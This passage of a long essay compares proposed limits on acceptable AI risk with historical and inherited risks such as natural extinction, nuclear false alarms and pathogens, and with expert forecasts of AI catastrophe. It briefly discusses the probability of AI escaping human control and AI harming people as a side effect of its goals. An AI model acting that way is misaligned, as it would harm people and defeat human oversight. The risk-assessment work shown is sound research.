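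*Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025), a blog post, describes Tegmark's proposal for a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark and three of his students recommend calculating it, and he has put the chance that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. Estimating the constant doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. It could help to enforce a limit, but only if developers could calculate the constant far more reliably than Compton apparently calculated his probability.

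Other proposals start from industrial practice. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers set a risk tolerance, a level of risk they commit not to exceed, and eventually express it as probability multiplied by severity. Its example is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

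This limit is too loose for extinction. If 10,000 aircraft were in the air at all times, the rule would allow a catastrophic failure roughly every eleven years. An airline industry can survive that and learn from each crash. If a typical airliner carries 200 people, the death of eight billion would be 40 million times as many deaths as one crash. Dividing the aviation limit by 40 million to adjust for this severity gives about 1 in 46 billion a century.

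When that framework appeared in February 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance. In December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider 7% for this part of its safety policy. The company had described capabilities that would be too dangerous, such as helping a non-expert make and use a weapon of mass destruction, but had not said how likely or how severe a disaster it would accept. A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to act, but outsiders can't use it to judge how much risk remains afterwards.

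There is some disagreement about whether AI limits need to be numerical. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that quantifying rare disasters may not always be feasible. It asks governments to decide how severe a harm society will accept, and calls for thresholds specific enough for different evaluators to reach the same verdict about a model. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) more readily accepts rough probabilities, since the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and a decision had to be made. The title refers to the principle that a bigger potential disaster calls for action at a lower probability. Critics worry that this principle would let anyone block an activity by inventing a large enough disaster, but the reply is that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

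Economists have also tried to derive a limit from the benefits of AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who can build AI that either causes immediate extinction or makes the economy grow much faster. The limit is the probability of extinction at which the planner is indifferent between building the AI and not building it. Faster growth raises the limit, but under some assumptions about how people value consumption, it is close to zero.

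In this model, a more patient planner accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction, because they give more weight to the growth that follows if all goes well. Kent also gave weight to the future but reached the opposite conclusion, because he counted the lives that extinction would prevent and left out the gains from success. Like the cost-benefit test that Fletcher opposed, the model does not account for whether the people exposed to the danger are the ones who benefit.

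The table converts the numerical limits to a century. It counts a single project once and multiplies annual limits by a hundred.

| Limit | As stated | Highest risk over a century | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation rule, for one aircraft always in flight | 1 in a billion per hour | 1 in 1,140 | Industrial practice |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, for AI | 0.001% a century | 1 in 100,000 | Fixed ceiling |
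| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million, once | 1 in 330,000 | Danger weighed against losing the war |
| Example by Ord and colleagues | 1,000 expected deaths, once | 1 in 6.5 million | Expected loss |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 10 million | Comparison with natural risk |
| Bound that Dar and colleagues considered safe | 2 in 100 million, once | 1 in 50 million | Physicists' judgement |
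| Aviation rule, adjusted for eight billion deaths | None | 1 in 46 billion | Industrial practice and expected loss |
| Kent, present lives only | 1 in 10^15 a year | 1 in 10^13 | Radiation policy and expected loss |
| Kent, including future lives | 1 in 10^22 a year | 1 in 10^20 | The same, with equal weight for later lives |

Even excluding the unadjusted aviation rule, the strictest limit is 10^15 times lower than the loosest. Most of the difference comes from whether people adjust for the number of deaths and whether they count people who would never be born. Fairness plays only a small part in these limits. The asteroid test depends on a claim about how much people may add to natural danger, and Kent's second limit gives future lives the same weight as present ones, but neither considers what future people receive in return for the risk.

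No one could currently show that a highly capable AI system meets even the 0.001% limit. If a developer's safety argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, meeting the limit would require the chance of disaster, given that the argument was wrong, to be below 1%. Physicists could cite billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions as evidence of safety even if their theories were wrong. AI developers have no similar record for machines more capable than people, so they would need other safeguards that still work when the main argument is wrong.

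## What earlier generations faced and passed on

Humanity's survival is the same kind of evidence about risk as the cosmic rays. *Homo sapiens* has lived with asteroids, volcanoes and disease for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that fact to calculate how large the natural risk of extinction could be. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no observed rate to use, and adding up the known natural hazards would leave out the unknown ones.

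### How survival limits natural risk

The calculation assumes a constant annual extinction rate, μ. The chance of surviving *t* years is then:

Chance of survival = e^(−μ*t*)

If the risk of extinction is a constant *h* per year, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, which is close to e^(−*hT*) when *h* is small. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. At 1 in 100 million a year, it would be 99.8%. Humans did last that long, so the lower rate is far more believable.

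To get a ceiling from this, one decides how unlikely survival has to be before rejecting a rate, and then solves for μ:

- If survival had a 10% chance, then μ = 2.303 ÷ 200,000, which is about 1 in 87,000 a year.
- If survival had a one-in-a-million chance, then μ = 13.8 ÷ 200,000, which is about 1 in 14,000 a year.

Over a century these rates come to about 0.1% and 0.7%. The paper rules out a risk above 0.7% per century with near certainty and one above 0.1% with modest confidence. The probability that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000 also depends on how plausible high rates seemed before anyone looked at the record, so the 10% is not that probability.

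A longer record of human survival lowers both upper limits. Fossils from Morocco may push the origin of modern humans back to 315,000 years ago, which would lower the limits to about 1 in 137,000 and 1 in 23,000 a year. Counting from the start of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the first limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

The last figure is less convincing for a single species, because a genus survives as long as any of its species does, and *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* both died out. One estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is above the 1 in 870,000 limit.

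All of these are ceilings, and the true risk could be much lower. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years. The largest lava floods come about once in 32 million years, and dangerous supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are rarer still. Even if every one of these events killed everybody, the combined risk would be only about 0.002% a century. Super-eruptions, disease and unknown hazards could account for part of the difference between that and the 0.1% ceiling. The generation in the earlier example faced a natural risk of 0.1%. That baseline is generous because it treats the highest plausible natural risk as the actual risk.

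### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out, in discussing particle colliders, that only survivors can look back. If a species like ours always took 200,000 years to develop science, every species that studied its own past would find at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous the world was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a second event to the model, the moment when humans become able to study their own history. They then recalculated the likelihoods using only the histories in which that moment came before extinction. They tried four assumptions about its timing:

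- It has the same chance of happening every year.
- Its chance rises over time, for instance because the population grows.
- It requires several steps in sequence, each of which happens at random.
- It takes a fixed number of years.

Under the first assumption, the bias is small. Even if science would normally take billions of years to appear, the 1 in 87,000 limit only loosens to about 1 in 53,000, and the 1 in 14,000 limit to about 1 in 12,000. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so within about 1,000 years, so their histories would be short. Our history is long, so the extinction rate was probably low.

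The second and third assumptions give similar results unless early science is almost impossible. For example, when the chance of science appearing rises over time, survivors at the 1 in 14,000 rate would expect a record as long as ours only if that chance was less than one in a trillion over the first 10,000 years.

The argument fails under the fourth assumption, because if science always takes 195,000 years to develop, then 195,000 of our 200,000 years of survival are no evidence. The paper rejects this assumption as overconfident because the timing of human development varied widely. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

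Farming may have needed the mild climate of the last 10,000 years, and science probably needed farming, so the harsher climate before then could have delayed both. But an earlier warm period lasted from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, and there is no obvious evidence that farming could not have started then.

Other species provide better evidence, because most of their extinctions didn't affect whether humans would be around to count them. The paper's estimates of mammal extinction rates are all well below the 1 in 14,000 limit. Some researchers thought the eruption of Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, had nearly wiped out humanity. If humans had survived it by extraordinary luck, other apes should show signs of a disaster at the same time. Most of them don't, and people in southern Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

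### Why the record reveals little about collapse

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, accepts that natural hazards have probably changed little during human history, but objects that the people exposed to them have changed a great deal. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and today's global economy is far younger.

For most of history, solar storms did people almost no harm. A storm in 1859 disrupted telegraphs, and one of the same size today could damage power networks, satellites and pipelines, with losses that some studies put in the trillions of dollars. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once in 500 years.

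Other natural hazards have also become more dangerous in modern conditions. A disease that killed one isolated band of prehistoric people would have left no trace, but travellers could now carry it around the world. A small asteroid can explode with the force of a nuclear weapon. Baum counts seven such explosions between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some military reaction, and he thinks a future one could start a nuclear war by mistake.

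The survival formula gives much weaker limits when the record is shorter. With the same 10% cut-off, 10,000 years without a worldwide collapse of civilisation only shows that the risk is below about 2.3% a century. For an industrial civilisation that has lasted 200 years, the limit is 68% a century, which rules out very little.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recognise that modern conditions can make natural hazards worse. But a natural disease could pose more than a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction only if people had made natural risk at least 14 times larger than the researchers' strictest ceiling allows. People would then have caused most of that danger. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. The ceiling still holds for natural extinction, but nobody has a comparable ceiling for collapse. A generation that builds a power grid unable to withstand a solar storm also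 passes on some risk, even though it didn't cause the storm.

Baum also shows why the contrast between natural and human-made risk is easy to overstate. A simple formula for disasters that have never happened gives an annual probability of 1 ÷ 3*n*, where *n* is the number of years without one. That is about 1 in 600,000 for 200,000 years, and about 0.4% for the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and his paper. But the formula would give the same 0.4% for any 77-year-old invention, including a harmless one, so the higher figure means only that the record is too short to rule out a high risk.

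### Disasters that people did survive

Past generations faced many disasters that fell far short of extinction. Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe* lists 17 events that each killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. Eleven have happened since 1500, which implies that the chance of such an event is about 2% a year, or 87% a century. Six of those eleven were famines, three were epidemics and two were the world wars.

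Only two events on the list killed more than 10% of humanity: the Plague of Justinian, which killed about 15% in the sixth century, and the Black Death, which killed about 27% in the fourteenth. Steinhardt finds that, above the 1% threshold, disasters become rarer roughly in proportion to their death toll. He therefore puts the rate of disasters that kill 10% at 0.2% a year, or 18% a century. Two events in nearly 1,500 years give a similar rate of about 0.14% a year.

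Extending this pattern to extinction would be a mistake. At a death toll of 100%, it implies an extinction risk of 0.02% a year, or 2% a century. That is nearly three times the strictest ceiling on natural extinction risk, and at that rate humans would have had almost no chance of lasting 200,000 years.

Records of recent centuries are also more complete than those of earlier ones, which exaggerates any increase in disasters over time. Steinhardt suspects this explains much of the apparent peak between 1850 and 1950.

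These disasters show what earlier generations lived through, but they are a poor guide to the risks those generations passed on. Nobody in 1300 had created the risk of the Black Death through a choice that later generations could fairly blame them for. Bad policy and war caused or worsened many famines, but those famines mostly harmed people alive at the time.

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

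One way to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war is to count how often it has nearly happened. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) compiled 60 incidents, including the bombing of Japan. They divide the paths to war into 14 scenarios with two main branches, one in which a state deliberately strikes first and one in which it launches because it wrongly believes it is already under attack.

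The false alarms had ordinary causes. In 1979 a technician loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into a working American warning computer. The next year, bomber crews prepared for take-off because of a faulty computer chip. In 1995 Russia mistook a Norwegian rocket for a possible attack.

Incidents like these lead to an estimate of annual risk only through a second number:

Annual risk = incidents per year × chance that an incident leads to war

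The list contains about 0.8 incidents a year, excluding 1945. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, the risk would be 0.8% a year, or 55% a century. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the risk would be 0.08% a year, or about 8% a century.

Historians disagree about how great the risk was even in single incidents. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. By other accounts, Savitsky was angry but never close to firing.

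Baum and colleagues cite one study that finds many close calls with nuclear war since 1945 and another that finds none, and they decline to give a probability. Their caution seems right, because the same false alarm can be evidence of danger or that the safeguards worked. Their list of incidents also covers the United States better than more secretive countries.

The US government's public estimates of the risk of nuclear war fell from 10% a year at the start of the Cold War to 0.1% a year in the 1980s. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis between one in three and even. In 2008 the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman estimated that children then faced a 10% chance of dying from a nuclear weapon, according to Vice. His estimate is close to a direct measure of inherited risk, since those children had no part in building the arsenals.

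### From a false alarm to a launch

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use a fault tree, which works backwards from a disaster through the failures that could cause it. They consider only a war between the United States and Russia in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. In the main sequence, four things have to happen:

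1. A satellite or radar detects a false sign of attack. American systems recorded between 43 and 255 such alarms a year from 1977 to 1983.
2. A second type of sensor seems to confirm it. Confirmed alarms occurred twice a year in three of those seven years and not at all in the other four.
3. Officials take the alarm seriously enough to brief the national leaders.
4. The leaders decide to launch before anyone discovers the mistake.

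During a crisis, one unresolved alarm could be enough without the second step. The model multiplies the rate of alarms by the chance of each later failure, then adds the results for the different paths. It also includes nuclear terrorism that one side mistakes for an attack by the other. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, the model repeats the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

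The model's average estimate is a 2% chance of war a year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. Crises therefore account for about half of the average risk, although under the model's assumptions the two countries are in crisis less than 0.2% of the time. If the annual chance stays constant, the median gives about a 60% chance of war over a century, and the two ends of the interval give 2% and more than 99.9%.

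The fourth step causes much of this uncertainty. No leader has ever launched because of a false alarm, so there is no frequency to use. The model starts by treating every probability of a launch as equally likely, then lowers its estimate for each alarm that didn't lead to one. After *n* such alarms, the expected chance of a launch is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). The model treats the third step the same way, so fewer past alarms make each one look more likely to reach the leaders. As a result, halving the number of alarms cuts the estimated risk of war by less than half.

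The alarm data are also more than forty years old and come from one country. Barrett and colleagues warn that some of the model's inputs are probably too high, but that it leaves out other ways the system could fail. They advise giving more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular results. RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States didn't appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk.

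The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both lowered their alert levels half the time, it would fall to about 0.5%. On these figures, much of the danger is avoidable without disarmament, so a generation that doesn't reduce it is responsible for some of the danger it passes on, even though it inherited the weapons.

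### From nuclear war to extinction

Even a very large nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The worst effects would come from smoke that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. A group led by Jon Reisner expects less smoke and milder effects. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reported in 2025 that Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, considers nuclear war unlikely to cause human extinction.

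Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this last step by supposing that 0.1% of nuclear wars would end humanity. With Kennedy's lower estimate of one in three, the extinction risk in 1962 would have been about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their strictest upper limit on natural extinction risk. They take this as a sign that human-made risks are larger than natural ones.

A crisis year is not a typical year, though. Combining the same 0.1% with the fault tree's median gives a much lower figure:

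0.9% × 0.1% = 0.0009% a year, or about 0.09% a century

That is slightly below the looser natural ceiling of 0.1% but far above the 0.002% for the known cosmic and volcanic hazards. But the 0.1% isn't based on evidence, so we can't tell from nuclear history alone how large a risk of extinction people have inherited. The risk of a permanent collapse could be much higher, depending on whether the survivors could rebuild, which researchers also disagree about.

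### Climate change and engineered pathogens

Earlier generations have passed on some harm from climate change that is already certain, but how bad it could get is still an open question. The latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which makes the most extreme outcomes less probable than they once seemed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an older, rough suggestion of a 1% chance of 20°C of warming, which would leave most of the planet too hot for people.

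However, the panel uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, so values outside the range remain possible. In one model, some low clouds break up at about three times today's level of carbon dioxide, which adds another 8°C of warming. Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both think the direct risk of extinction is very low. Luke Kemp and colleagues replied in 2022 that researchers had studied the worst cases far too little, including how warming could make war or disease more dangerous. There is no reliable estimate of the probability of extinction from climate change to include in a baseline.

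Engineered pathogens are a newer danger, with even less history to judge them by. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, but it was a natural virus. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged in 2017 that a biological weapon was extremely unlikely to kill everyone, although they didn't rule it out. Ord's personal estimate for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics is far higher, at 1 in 30 over a century.

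In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. They feared that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Nobody had built one yet, so people could still choose not to pass this danger on to later generations.

### Dangers that earlier generations reduced

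Earlier generations also made the world safer in some respects. A smallpox epidemic that began in Mexico in 1519 killed about 6 million people, more than 1% of everyone alive. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated. People born since then have inherited a world without it, apart from the virus stocks that two laboratories keep. Some danger remains, because most younger people would have no immunity if the virus returned.

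Famine has also declined. Steinhardt counts nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, but only one in the second half. He expects the gains from better farming and food storage to last. He is less confident about the decline in major wars.

Astronomers have removed most of the uncertainty about large asteroids. An asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about every 500,000 years, or a risk of about 1 in 5,000 a century. Astronomers have now found about 95% of these asteroids, and none of those found is on course to hit the Earth. Ord puts the remaining risk for the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. Astronomers lowered the estimate by learning where the asteroids are headed, without changing any asteroid's path. Their searches could also give later people time to deflect one that is on course to hit.

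The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023 and 12,187 in January 2026, by Kristensen and Korda's counts. A war with fewer weapons would probably do less damage, but the cuts do little to prevent a false alarm from starting a war.

How far these achievements offset the new dangers depends on which outcome one counts. Eradicating smallpox and reducing famine made disasters that kill 1% of humanity less likely, but hardly changed the risk of extinction. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide, which are more plausible causes of extinction, account for a risk of only about 0.0017% a century. Eliminating that risk would offset less than a fiftieth of the 0.09% calculated above for nuclear war. Under a net-change baseline, the generations since 1945 may therefore have made later people safer from epidemics and famine while adding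 to their risk of extinction. Disarmament counts little in these generations' favour, because they built the weapons they later dismantled.

The trend may also have reversed. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) find in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND report on six kinds of threat, that global catastrophic risk has risen in recent years and will probably keep rising over the next decade. They don't expect asteroids or supervolcanoes to contribute to the increase.

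### How an assumption became an estimate

The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, is the source of a much-quoted figure for the total risk of extinction of 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. The review assumed this figure and didn't derive it from evidence about asteroids, wars or anything else. It needed to allow for the chance that future people won't exist when deciding how much weight to give them.

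Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, describes how a 2016 report on catastrophic risks by the Global Priorities Project, a research group, presented a figure from the Stern Review. The main text said that the Review "suggested" a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. A full-page quotation then called the figure an "estimate" and added that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

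*The Atlantic* built an article around the comparison. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out where the number came from, the group published a correction and the magazine changed its article. In its note, the magazine gave the assumption as a ".01 chance", which was ten times too high.

The report had acknowledged elsewhere that nobody could estimate the annual risk reliably, and Sandman thinks the correction was handled well. Still, the number could badly distort an argument about baselines. It is nearly fourteen times the strictest ceiling on natural risk and about a hundred times the illustrative figure for nuclear extinction. Someone who mistook it for the historical norm would conclude that Ord's estimate of about a 10% risk from unaligned AI this century was hardly unusual.

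### The inherited risks compared

The table converts annual rates to a century on the assumption that they stay constant.

| Risk | Outcome | Figure and period | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | Extinction | Below 0.1% a century, or 0.7% with near certainty | 200,000 years of survival | A ceiling, which doesn't cover collapse |
| Asteroids at least 1 km wide | Impact | 1 in 120,000 over the coming century | Telescope surveys | Unclear how many people would die |
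| All disasters since 1500 | At least 1% of people die within a decade | 2% a year, or 87% a century | Count of 11 events | Uneven records, and none since 1945 |
| All disasters | At least 10% of people die within a decade | 0.2% a year, or 18% a century | Extrapolation from smaller disasters | Only two known cases, both before 1500 |
| False alarm between the US and Russia | Nuclear war | Median of 0.9% a year, or 60% a century | Fault tree | No data on whether leaders would launch |
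| The same false alarm | Extinction | 0.09% a century | Fault tree, with 0.1% of wars assumed fatal to all | The 0.1% is only an illustration |
| Climate change | Extinction | No reliable figure | Climate models | Little research on extreme warming |
| Engineered pathogens | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 30 over a century | One researcher's judgement | No past cases |
| All causes, in the Stern Review | Extinction | 0.1% a year, or 9.5% a century | Modelling assumption | Not an estimate |

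## Expert estimates of AI risk beside other risks

Humanity has no record of survival or near misses with AI systems more capable than people, so every estimate of the risk they pose is somebody's judgement. These estimates are most useful when the same people also estimate the risks from nuclear war, disease and asteroids. Someone who exaggerates small probabilities will probably exaggerate all of them, so some of the error cancels out in the ratio between two of their estimates.

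### Ord's table and the 2022 tournament

The best-known comparison is in philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six, with AI accounting for more than half of that. These figures are his own considered judgement, not the result of a calculation.

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, put similar questions to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Eighty participants were experts in AI, nuclear weapons and other relevant subjects. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over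 four stages. They could win prizes for persuasive written reasons. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so participants also predicted one another's forecasts and earned more if they were right.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. The superforecasters' medians appear below beside Ord's figures:

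| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

Ord's figures should be somewhat higher than the superforecasters', because his outcome includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects and his period is twenty years longer. But he and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear weapons, while his figure is 26 times theirs for AI and 330 times theirs for engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' pathogen estimates had less discussion behind them. The institute asked for them only in a survey after the tournament, because its funders worried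 about spreading dangerous ideas.

The superforecasters' extinction estimates for individual causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% estimate for all causes. They estimated the total in a separate question, and medians from separate questions need not add up.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. For nuclear weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its median nuclear expert gave an 8% chance of catastrophe and a 0.55% chance of extinction. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* lists the median expert's estimates for all causes as 20% and 6%.

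### AI compared with nuclear weapons

Dividing the extinction risk from AI by the extinction risk from nuclear weapons gives similar answers for both groups:

- Superforecasters: 0.38% ÷ 0.074% ≈ 5.1
- Experts: 3% ÷ 0.55% ≈ 5.5

The experts' ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is less reliable because it compares the median AI risk estimate from 29 AI experts with the median nuclear risk estimate from 13 nuclear experts, and each group may have overrated the danger it studies. A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also produced a ratio of five, with 5% for superintelligent AI and 1% for nuclear war. Ord's ratio is 100.

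The superforecasters considered AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. Their extinction figure for AI is 18% of their catastrophe figure. For nuclear weapons it is less than 2%, so they thought a nuclear catastrophe would almost certainly leave survivors. Forecasters pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live in the Arctic tundra or on isolated Pacific islands. Some argued similarly that AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing people in remote places. Others replied that AI systems might use up resources that people need, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of some other goal.

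Most of the estimated extinction risk from AI also falls after 2050. The superforecasters put the risk at 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so more than nine-tenths of it comes in the second half of the century. The AI experts put it at 1.1% by 2050, which leaves nearly two-thirds of their estimate for the later period. Many of the people exposed to that later risk have not been born yet. Today's adults pass on only part of it, though, because people in 2070 will make their own decisions about which systems to build.

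The institute also asked how likely extinction from AI would be if, by 2070, somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median for 2200 was 3%. The AI experts' median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%.

These conditional figures are better than overall estimates for judging whether it is fair to build such systems. An overall estimate can be low simply because the forecaster doubts that anyone will succeed, and this doubt does not excuse somebody who does. Similarly, if a man plans to fire a gun into a crowd but will probably fail to find a gun, the chance that he hurts anyone may be small, but that is little help in judging whether he may shoot if he finds one.

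### Why the two sides did not converge

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that after months of argument neither side had materially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads.

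The format is probably not the whole explanation. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, note that adversarial collaboration on AI risk took months but produced little convergence. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about present facts.

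The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what current systems can do. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Two people who disagree in this way could accept the same baseline risk and still reach opposite conclusions about AI, and more discussion of fairness wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

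### How the tournament's forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The clearest finding in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is that participants underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

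The experts could still be wrong about extinction. They were too optimistic about green technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the scored questions. People's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk. Most individuals were also less accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change.

The errors about AI progress matter because the superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive late. They gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Someone who now expects AGI much earlier than they did has grounds, on the superforecasters' own reasoning, to move from their 0.225% estimate towards their 1% estimate, even without trusting the experts more.

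However, the people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction. Among the top fifth by this measure, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for five AI experts. The institute thought this skill might carry over to long-range forecasting. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may simply know each other's views.

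### The 2026 expert panel

The institute now runs a standing survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked the panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of a catastrophe that AI directly causes:

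| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts put the risk from all causes at 15% by 2100 in the rapid scenario. The institute divided each expert's AI estimate by that expert's estimate for all causes. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. So if progress is rapid, the typical expert thinks AI is about twice as dangerous as everything else combined. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for AI was about 24% of their median for all causes.

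The panel disagreed partly about what to count as AI risk. Some experts argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others regarded wars and pandemics as large risks in their own right. One could count a nuclear war started by an AI error under either AI or war, but counting it under both would exaggerate the total risk passed on.

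An overall estimate also requires the chance of each scenario. If rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance (illustrative numbers), the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be 4%. The panel has made forecasts about slow, moderate and rapid progress. After a reader commented on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute agreed to make clear that these figures concern which scenario best matches reality. The reader also suspects that the figures aren't probabilities, because respondents predicted what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario.

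Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. The vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest samples come from the research group AI Impacts. According to its *FAQ*, it surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest results appeared in September 2026, more than eighteen months after the researchers answered. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in Hungarian, the group invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed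 people it had invited by mistake.

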